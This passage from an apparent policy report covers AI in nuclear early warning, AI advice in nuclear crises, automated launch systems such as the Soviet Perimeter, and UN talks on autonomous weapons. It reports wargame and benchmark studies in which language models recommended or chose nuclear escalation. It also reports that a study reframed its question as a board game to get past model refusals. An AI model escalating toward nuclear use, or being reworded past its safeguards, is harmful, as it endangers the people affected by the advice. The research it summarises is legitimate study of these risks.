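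A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because rivals move forces, jam sensors and perhaps send false signals. If the false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the 91% would fall to about 50%. Leaders who still relied on the peacetime rate would not notice this drop.

Checking a second kind of sensor greatly reduces the danger from false alarms. Suppose the radars also detect 99% of attacks. If satellites raise an alarm in the crisis but the radars detect nothing when the missiles should be in view, the chance of an attack drops from 91% to about 9%. A few extra minutes can therefore help more than a better satellite, if officers use them to wait for the radars.

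The United States requires confirmation from two independent sensing methods, a practice called dual phenomenology. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm in one of every 10,000 peacetime hours, and their errors were independent, an alarm from both would be about 99% likely to be real. If one in every 100 false satellite alarms also affected the radars, perhaps through shared software, that probability would fall to about 50%. Scharre and Depp ask whether the United States should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. This would help only if the systems did not make the same mistakes, which would be hard to guarantee if both were trained on similar simulations.

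### Why the error rates are hard to know

There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so nobody can train or test software on data from one. Software can learn what a single rocket looks like from the thousands of real launches that satellites have observed, including missile tests, space launches and conventional attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated data. But developers still have to imagine what hundreds of missiles would look like if an enemy was also jamming sensors and attacking satellites.

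False alarms are easier to count, but showing that they are rare still takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, its operators would have to run it for about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, without one. For a rate below one in 100,000 hours, they would need 34 years. Engineers can speed this up by replaying old sensor data, but replays cannot include types of false signal that have not happened yet. A major software update would also make the earlier record less useful, and operators could learn little from a calm decade about how the system would perform in a crisis.

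The 99% and one in 10,000 in the example are therefore much more precise than anything a real government could know about its AI. A system might display "99% confidence" in an attack, but the software would calculate that number partly from simulated attacks. An officer under pressure could easily mistake it for a measured success rate.

### More time to check, or false confidence

The case for AI in early warning is that it could give people more time to catch a mistake. Horowitz argues that faster detection could give a leader longer to think and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. People are more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgments when they have little time to reason. Chris McGuire, speaking in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, goes further, saying AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though he accepts restrictions on using it in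 the decision to employ nuclear weapons.

Daryl Kimball argues almost the opposite in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He thinks the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight, both of decisions and of the plans behind them. Whether Horowitz or Kimball is right depends on what governments do with the time they save. They could give the president longer to decide or use it to launch sooner. They could also cut staff, removing some of the people who might spot an error.

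In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, worries most about false confidence. He argues that AI outside the formal warning system can also influence nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and communications systems feed into them. For example, image-recognition software might wrongly report that a rival has moved its missile launchers out of their bases. An analyst could include the report in a summary, perhaps with help from a language model, and the summary could reach the president's advisers without any mention of AI. In the Bayes example, that report could raise their prior from one in a million to one in 1,000. The next false alarm would then seem 91% likely to be real, even if the warning system itself used no AI.

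AI that tries to predict a launch raises a similar problem. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that the United States is increasingly building AI into systems for predicting nuclear launches. This is part of an approach called "left of launch", which means stopping a missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike. Operators can't check a prediction against radar, as they can a satellite warning, because there is no missile in flight. Acting on a wrong prediction could start the war it was supposed to prevent. It is hard to tell from public evidence how far this work has got.

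Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest mapping how an invented threat report could get past each safeguard. Backup systems might correct it automatically. If they fail, operators might check the original sensor data. If they don't, the report goes forward and officers prepare strike options on the basis of it. Some invented numbers show how these safeguards interact:

| | Original system | AI, with checks | AI, with careless checks |
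|---|---|---|---|
| False attack reports | One a year | One in ten years | One in ten years |
| Backup systems miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader acts on it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

In this example, AI makes false reports ten times rarer. The danger falls tenfold if operators keep checking, but if they trust the software so much that they miss half its errors, the danger is five times greater than without AI. Experiments on automation bias make it plausible that operators would check less, though none measured this in a nuclear warning centre. The leader might also be more willing to act on a report from a system with an excellent record, which would make the result in the last column worse.

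In a 2024 article, Scharre and Depp say they think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and by making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, but only if militaries design the work around what people and machines each do well. People who only watch a machine tend to miss its rare errors, so an operator who takes part in the analysis throughout is a better safeguard.

Much of their article is about details that a general promise to keep a "human in the loop" leaves open. These include whether operators should see the raw sensor data or only the software's conclusion, and whether an officer may pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without understanding the data behind it. The wording of messages also matters. If software detects that a crew is fuelling a missile, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first describes what the software has detected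 and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, while the second is a guess about what the crew intends. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists also saw useful roles for AI in NC3 and risks that better policy could reduce (FAS 2026).

### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz's model explains why the same software might be dangerous in one decade and helpful in another. It compares how well people think a technology works with how well it really works, and has three stages:

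1. **Overtrust.** Excitement about a new technology runs ahead of its performance. Suppose that 80% of the software's warnings are correct but officers think 95% are. They check too little, and a false alarm is more likely to get through.
2. **Undertrust.** After some failures, officers lose faith while engineers keep improving the software. Now 98% of its warnings are correct, but officers think only 85% are. Horowitz calls this a trust gap.
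3. **Calibration.** With experience and training, officers' trust comes to match the software's performance.

Undertrust can be dangerous in nuclear early warning because officers who distrust AI might ignore it when it flags an alarm as false. Saltini and Pan add that operators may hesitate when speed is essential. Horowitz allows that slight undertrust could be useful in missile detection, because officers who are a little too sceptical will keep checking.

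The model is a way of thinking about the problem and does not predict how long each stage will last. Horowitz notes that some technologies skip the early excitement, and that accidents can cause armed forces to abandon a technology. Calibration also seems harder to reach in nuclear warning than in most other uses of AI. Drivers learn how far to trust satellite navigation because they soon find out when it is wrong. Warning officers may learn how often their software raises false alarms, but they cannot learn from experience whether it recognises an attack unless one happens. If the software were updated often, they would also have to keep relearning how far to trust it. Horowitz recommends more training, and the West Point cadets' results give some support for this.

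### What nuclear-armed states are doing in 2026

Writers disagree about whether AI is already in NC3, partly because they define AI differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) explains that the AI already there follows rules written by people. Such a program might raise an alarm if an object exceeds a certain speed and height. Modern machine learning instead finds patterns in examples, and its conclusions can be much harder to explain.

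| State | Confirmed use | Plans or stated interest | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partly automated missile detection; machine learning for data analysis at Strategic Command; some AI work in NC3 cybersecurity | Software to combine sensor and intelligence data and reduce false missile tracks | How far AI will go in predicting launches |
| Russia | Older rule-based software | Experts report interest in early threat detection | More risk-taking, to make up for weaker conventional forces |
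| China, France, United Kingdom | Older rule-based software | Experts report interest in early threat detection | Whether any has added machine learning to its warning system |
| India, Israel | Little public information | Little public information | Any use of AI in nuclear warning |
| Pakistan, North Korea | Little public information | Little public information | Temptation to automate because their forces are vulnerable |

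The entries on rule-based software and early threat detection come from Saltini's project, which held confidential discussions with experts from the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Official sources gave few details. A speaker in ChinaTalk says that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. The Irregular Warfare Center describes faster AI systems across all nine nuclear-armed states. This may be accurate for their armed forces in general, but there is much less public evidence about nuclear warning.

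More is known about the United States. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi describes both projects. They show clear interest in using AI for missile warning, but they do not establish that operators rely on it yet.

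Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. By March 2026, according to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command had called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they helped analyse vast amounts of data. Both statements could be true, because Strategic Command does a lot of planning and analysis outside the formal NC3 system, but the later one makes Shanahan's concern about indirect influence more pressing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reported in September 2026 that AI was beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise and that governments had only a limited understanding of the risks.

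In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their argument two years later and found less activity than the more alarming accounts suggest. They write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. They see modest diplomatic progress because China has joined the United States in publicly supporting human control over nuclear weapons. Their assessment came three months before the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, so interest in missile warning may have grown since. Their findings offer limited reassurance about AI's indirect influence, because intelligence analysis is one of the areas where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest.

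Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to accept riskier automation, because saving two minutes matters much more to a government that fears losing its weapons in the first half-hour than to one that is sure it can retaliate. This could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI at the core of nuclear command, and why Russia has been more interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation, but presents this as a hypothesis.

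The hypothesis is plausible, and Saltini and Pan also expect states at a strategic disadvantage to accept more risk. Yet the United States, which has good reason to trust its submarines, has the best-documented AI projects. That may reflect its greater openness and larger budget, and Horowitz's claim covers only dangerous uses of AI. Testing his claim would require knowing what vulnerable states have built, which they have strong reasons to hide. Competition could also weaken the pattern. Saltini warns that fear of falling behind a rival might push any of the five recognised nuclear powers to adopt systems before they have proved reliable.

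Horowitz thinks autocratic leaders, who often distrust their own officers, might use algorithms to centralise control and reduce the risk that someone disobeys a nuclear order. Such a leader might see an officer like Petrov as a weakness and automate his job, which would remove the person most likely to question a false alarm.

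## AI advice and automated launch in nuclear crises

An autocrat who automated the job of an officer like Petrov would still have to decide whether to launch. An AI decision-support system might advise the leader, or the leader might authorise a machine to launch nuclear weapons by itself under certain conditions. Nobody outside government knows of a leader who has used AI advice in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from simulations, surveys and one secretive Soviet system. None of it concerns conventional autonomous weapons.

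### What AI advice could change

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) makes a cautious case for AI advice. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, points out that a president facing a nuclear attack would have a few minutes and a short menu of prepared plans. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, staff might not be able to draw up a new plan in time, let alone estimate how many civilians it would kill, but software perhaps could. Ford accepts that a president with experienced advisers and a day to think might do better, but neither would be available during an attack.

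In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries that an algorithm might leave the more creative ways of ending a crisis off its list of options, and that automation bias could lead a president under stress to accept that list. Ford and Kimball could both be right, because software that produces 20 versions of a nuclear strike in a minute gives a president more strikes to choose from but may also draw attention away from telephoning the other side.

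### Payne's simulated crises

Whether such advice would be dangerous depends partly on what language models tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed test so far. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

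The two states loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each turn works as follows:

1. Both players assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move.
2. Each player states an intention and chooses an action, which need not match. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The 30 options range from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities.
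3. The player who chose the more escalatory action gains territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions brings a bigger gain. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces.
4. Any action at the nuclear level carries a 5–15% chance of an accident, which makes it one to three steps more severe. Only the player who had the accident knows that it was one.

A player could win by gaining a large enough lead in territory. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the player with more territory at the deadline won.

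| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level Payne counts as nuclear use | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Threatened an all-out nuclear attack, or went further | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |
| Won, without a deadline | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Won, with a deadline | 75% | 33% | 38% |

Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21. He counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and that range includes two threats, one against major cities and the other a final warning before an all-out attack. Claude's most severe action was often the threat against cities, so some of its recorded "use" may have been only a threat. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from the accident rule, which pushed less severe choices by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

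GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the nuclear-use level in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne suspects that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation but no fixed limit, though he cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training methods. Even GPT-5.2's most severe plans specified military targets and avoided cities.

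No model chose any of the eight concessions among its 30 options. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only 77 of 285 conditional threats, or 27%.

### How much the games prove

The rules account for some of this. Players who made concessions lost ground and gained very little in return, while a nuclear strike could win the game outright. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the players had read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model that attacks after reading this is partly doing as its instructions suggest. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

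The models also faced no real consequences. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that language models may lack it. Human players in a wargame don't face real destruction either, so the natural test would be to have people play the same game, but Payne did not do this. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. But that crisis had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

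Payne's results fit a pattern in earlier work. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several language models run invented countries, choosing actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz report that all the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and nuclear attacks were rare. They add that a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

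No one seems to have published a repeat of Payne's game with newer models, but two studies from August 2026 asked some of these models about nuclear decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to advise real countries. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

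The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On about a third of them, no answer came up more than three times. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a prejudice or a reasonable judgment about a weak state's position, and the study does not show which.

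In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on whether to launch in the last round of a contest with an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Launching guarantees victory in every version of the scenario, but in one the state is already winning easily and has no need to launch. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still advised a launch in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese.

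A follow-up experiment suggests that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With the same English question and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the launch rate was 37%. The model mentioned moral costs far more often when it reasoned in Japanese, although the question did not raise them. Most of the other models launched almost every time in any language.

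GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes the effect of the test's design easy to see.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state that loses if it is behind when time runs out | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on one move against a defenceless opponent | 100% of runs |
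| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear-armed state | At most 1.9% of answers |

A game contains many decisions and an answer only one, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, this model's recommendations depend heavily on the text it is given first, so it can't accurately be called either hawkish or cautious. In a real crisis, an official in a hurry would be writing that text. Touchent also presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A president's staff might get a refusal too, and then reword the question until they got an answer.

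None of these studies included a leader who could ignore the advice. An example with invented numbers shows how the risk depends on how often leaders follow it. Suppose that without AI, leaders would use nuclear weapons in one of every 1,000 severe crises, and that software advising against it would change their minds half the time. That would lower the rate to 0.5 per 1,000 crises. But suppose the software also recommended nuclear use in about 20 of the other 999. If leaders followed one in 100 of those recommendations, they would add 0.2, for a total of 0.7, which is still lower than without AI. If they followed one in 20, they would add 1, for a total of 1.5, which is higher than without AI.

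### What makes officers trust AI

The officers who brief a leader would greatly influence how seriously the leader took such advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which the officers judged descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random, to work out which features raised or lowered trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

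The officers trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left people some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's chance of success. Oversight, especially international oversight, also increased their trust. Officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more. Rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, which is also evidence against that claim.

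That is mildly reassuring, but the officers had time to judge the descriptions, and a real warning would leave them only minutes. Lushenko also allows that trust may amount to over-reliance, and that people may trust a system because they see colleagues doing so. Nobody can test an AI adviser in a real nuclear crisis, and an international inspection regime would presumably make officers more willing to use one even if the inspectors had never tested it in a simulated crisis.

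### The Soviet Perimeter system

An adviser leaves the decision to a person, who can refuse. The Soviet Union came closer to automating the decision itself. It built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Somebody switched the system on.
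2. Sensors watched for the radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
3. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed the leaders were too. It transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

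Ford describes the last step differently, writing that Perimeter was apparently designed to launch all of Moscow's remaining nuclear weapons by itself. That would leave nobody in the bunker who could refuse to fire, the way Petrov refused to report an attack. The version with an official in the bunker is more detailed, and Ford's "apparently" suggests he is not certain, so the system was probably semi-automatic. Ford believes that Russia has kept it in service, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. Outsiders also have no good way to know whether Russia has since changed the last step.

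Perimeter was in some ways safer than its nickname suggests. It reacted to explosions rather than to warnings of an attack, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off, though an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion might have done so if it also cut communications with Moscow. The system could even have made a hasty launch less likely, because it assured leaders of retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call it a fundamentally defensive system. They worry that a state could use automation for attack, by invading a neighbour and then threatening automatic nuclear war against anyone who came to the neighbour's aid.

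### Why an automated threat might be believable

A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose states A and B are in a dispute. Winning it is worth 1 to either side, backing down alone is worth -1, and nuclear war is worth -100 to each of them. In each cell, A's result comes first.

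| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Let *p* be the chance, in B's view, that A will stand firm. Then standing firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* to B, and backing down is worth −*p*. B does better to back down if *p* is above one in 100, so even a slightly believable threat should work. But if B stands firm, A's leader has to choose between losing 1 and losing 100. B can see that any sane leader would then back down, so B puts *p* close to zero.

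A driver can solve this problem by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. Leaders can partly do the same by putting missiles on high alert, staking their reputation on a public threat, or letting junior commanders launch, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer set to launch when NATO aircraft take off does not weigh 1 against 100 unless someone has programmed it to.

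Commitment of this kind has obvious weaknesses. The other side has to know about the machine, but the Soviet leadership kept Perimeter secret, so it could not frighten anyone. The other side also has to believe that there is no hidden override, though any prudent leader would want one. If both states automate, neither can back down. A machine may also launch by mistake even after the opponent has given in. With the values in the table, A does better than a draw only if the chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis is below about 1%.

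Fear of a mistake can help the state making the threat. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite another of Schelling's images, two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe him. But if he moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to slip, and the other may give in. An unreliable launch system could put the same pressure on an opponent.

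### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more believable. Their respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

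In one version of the story, humans controlled the launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the second that the system was also switched on.

In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use, if NATO crossed the line, 12.3 percentage points more likely than the others did. They were also more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Overall support for crossing it still stayed between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's duty to defend Estonia and to some respondents' belief that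 Russia was bluffing.

The first survey may have exaggerated the effect, because it said explicitly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed about 1,060 more people without that wording. The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of parliament. There were too few of them to divide into groups, so each read both versions in random order.

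| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up; support for crossing the line fell about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

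The theory is that automating a threat makes it more credible, and that people back down for that reason. Only the first experiment supported both parts. In the second, automation made the threat more credible but did not clearly make people back down. The MPs became more willing to back down but did not think Russia was any more likely to fire. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* leaves out these differences when it reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

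Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for voters. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was part of the original theory. The result is also fragile, because nine points represents only about ten MPs, and people who see two versions side by side may feel they ought to answer them differently.

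Before the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automating a threat would provoke a backlash: the public would see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The survey found no significant difference on any of these between the automated and the human-controlled threat. Respondents already saw Russia as very dangerous in both versions, which left little room for automation to increase that perception. The earlier version of the study did find such a backlash when it compared the automated threat with a vaguer one that never mentioned nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat may therefore harm Russia in the long term, but automating it seems to add little to that harm.

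The effect could well be smaller in a real crisis, because the respondents knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was lying. The experiments also cover only one scenario in one country. The main reason to take the experiments seriously is that a leader might reach the same conclusion as Schwartz and Horowitz and be tempted to build the system. Schwartz and Horowitz add that automation might also strengthen conventional threats, but they did not test this. A blockade like the one Sacks imagines, in which uncrewed vessels fire on any ship that crosses a line, would be an example.

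### Proposals for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz present the argument, weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to respond. A surprise attack might destroy the American command system before the president could order retaliation, or panic the president into a bad decision. An enemy that knew retaliation would be automatic would have no reason to launch such an attack.

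The argument is based on a real weakness. Submarines can survive an attack on Washington, but their crews still need an order to launch. However, people can also give that order. According to the earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation makes a mistaken launch more likely, but an officer can notice that something is wrong.

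Critics mostly object that the machine might fail. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. They think machine learning could be less reliable than a rule-based system like Perimeter because its reasoning is opaque and it lacks real training data. Hackers might also trigger a launch or disable the system before an attack.

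A rough calculation shows how reliable a dead hand would have to be. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack meant to wipe out the American leadership is one in 10,000, and the system would halve it. It would prevent one such attack every 20,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch would be equally disastrous, the system must average less than one every 20,000 years to do more good than harm. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, its operators would have to run it for about 60,000 years without a mistaken launch. Requiring actual nuclear explosions before a launch, as Perimeter did, would make mistakes much rarer, but nobody could measure how much rarer.

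Ford doubts that many leaders would hand over a decision this important, though he does not rule it out for North Korea. He sees some logic in automation once an all-out nuclear war has begun. A state may then try to destroy as many of the enemy's remaining weapons as it can before they are fired, a strategy called damage limitation. Speed matters more than judgment at that stage, and Ford compares the machine to a ship's defensive gun set to automatic when several missiles are approaching.

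The comparison works only if somebody can tell that the war is all-out. After the first few nuclear explosions, each side might still hope to stop, and a machine that started hunting for the other side's remaining missiles would destroy that hope. Ford himself expects AI to be bad at managing escalation, because escalation depends on the fears and ambitions of the leaders on both sides. A person would therefore have to decide when to switch the machine on, probably within minutes and with damaged communications.

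## Rules and safeguards for autonomous weapons and nuclear command

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command. The law of armed conflict covers both, but its main purpose is to limit suffering, and a lawful attack on a warship can still start a larger war. The main restraints on escalation are therefore national policies, political pledges and the design of command systems.

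### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding when and where to activate a weapon, so nobody has to approve each attack.

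The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and deployment, unless the weapon is exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Operators also need adequate training and controls they can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, notes in a letter to the defence secretary that the weapons must operate within geographic limits and that their users must be able to stop them. Those two requirements matter most for escalation, because a drone confined to its assigned area won't pursue a tank across a border.

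In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The revision was due by early September, so some of the 2023 requirements may already have changed. Gallego worries that the revision will shorten testing and leave commanders less room for judgment.

Armies have a military reason to move faster. If an army takes six months to test guidance software and the enemy changes its jamming every three months, the software will be out of date before it reaches the front. But shorter testing would let more faults through, and the Patriot deaths in 2003 show that faults can kill. The pressure to deploy seems unlikely to ease soon. In December, Vincent reported that the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

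### The UN talks and their 2026 outcome

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

Support for negotiations looked strong before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which need not be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted fewer states, 98, in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

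*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority of states gave up one demand after another before the conference ended, before dawn on 21 November. They had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

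| | Previous mandate | Mandate for 2027–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Consider and formulate" | "Elaborate" |
| Product | "A set of elements of an instrument" | "An instrument" |
| Legal status | Left open | Left open until drafting ends |
| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus |

The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one (United Nations, 2025), since the group now has to draft a whole instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

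Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both governments also have a military reason not to give up these weapons, because a state that did so while its rival secretly kept them could lose a war.

Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty without those three could still protect civilians in many wars. It would do much less to prevent escalation, because the most dangerous encounters between autonomous weapons would probably involve at least one of those countries.

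Blanchard points out that governments are considering whether rules should cover security concerns as well as humanitarian harm. A ban on autonomous attacks against people, for instance, would still allow two fleets of uncrewed vessels to fire on each other. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would do more to reduce the risk of escalation.

### The February 2026 summit and the Anthropic dispute

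Voluntary commitments have been losing support too. In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, part of a series held outside the UN. Hiebert reports that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its declaration, *Pathways to Action*, which aimed to put principles from the earlier summits into practice. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous declaration in 2024. China had signed in 2023 but not in 2024.

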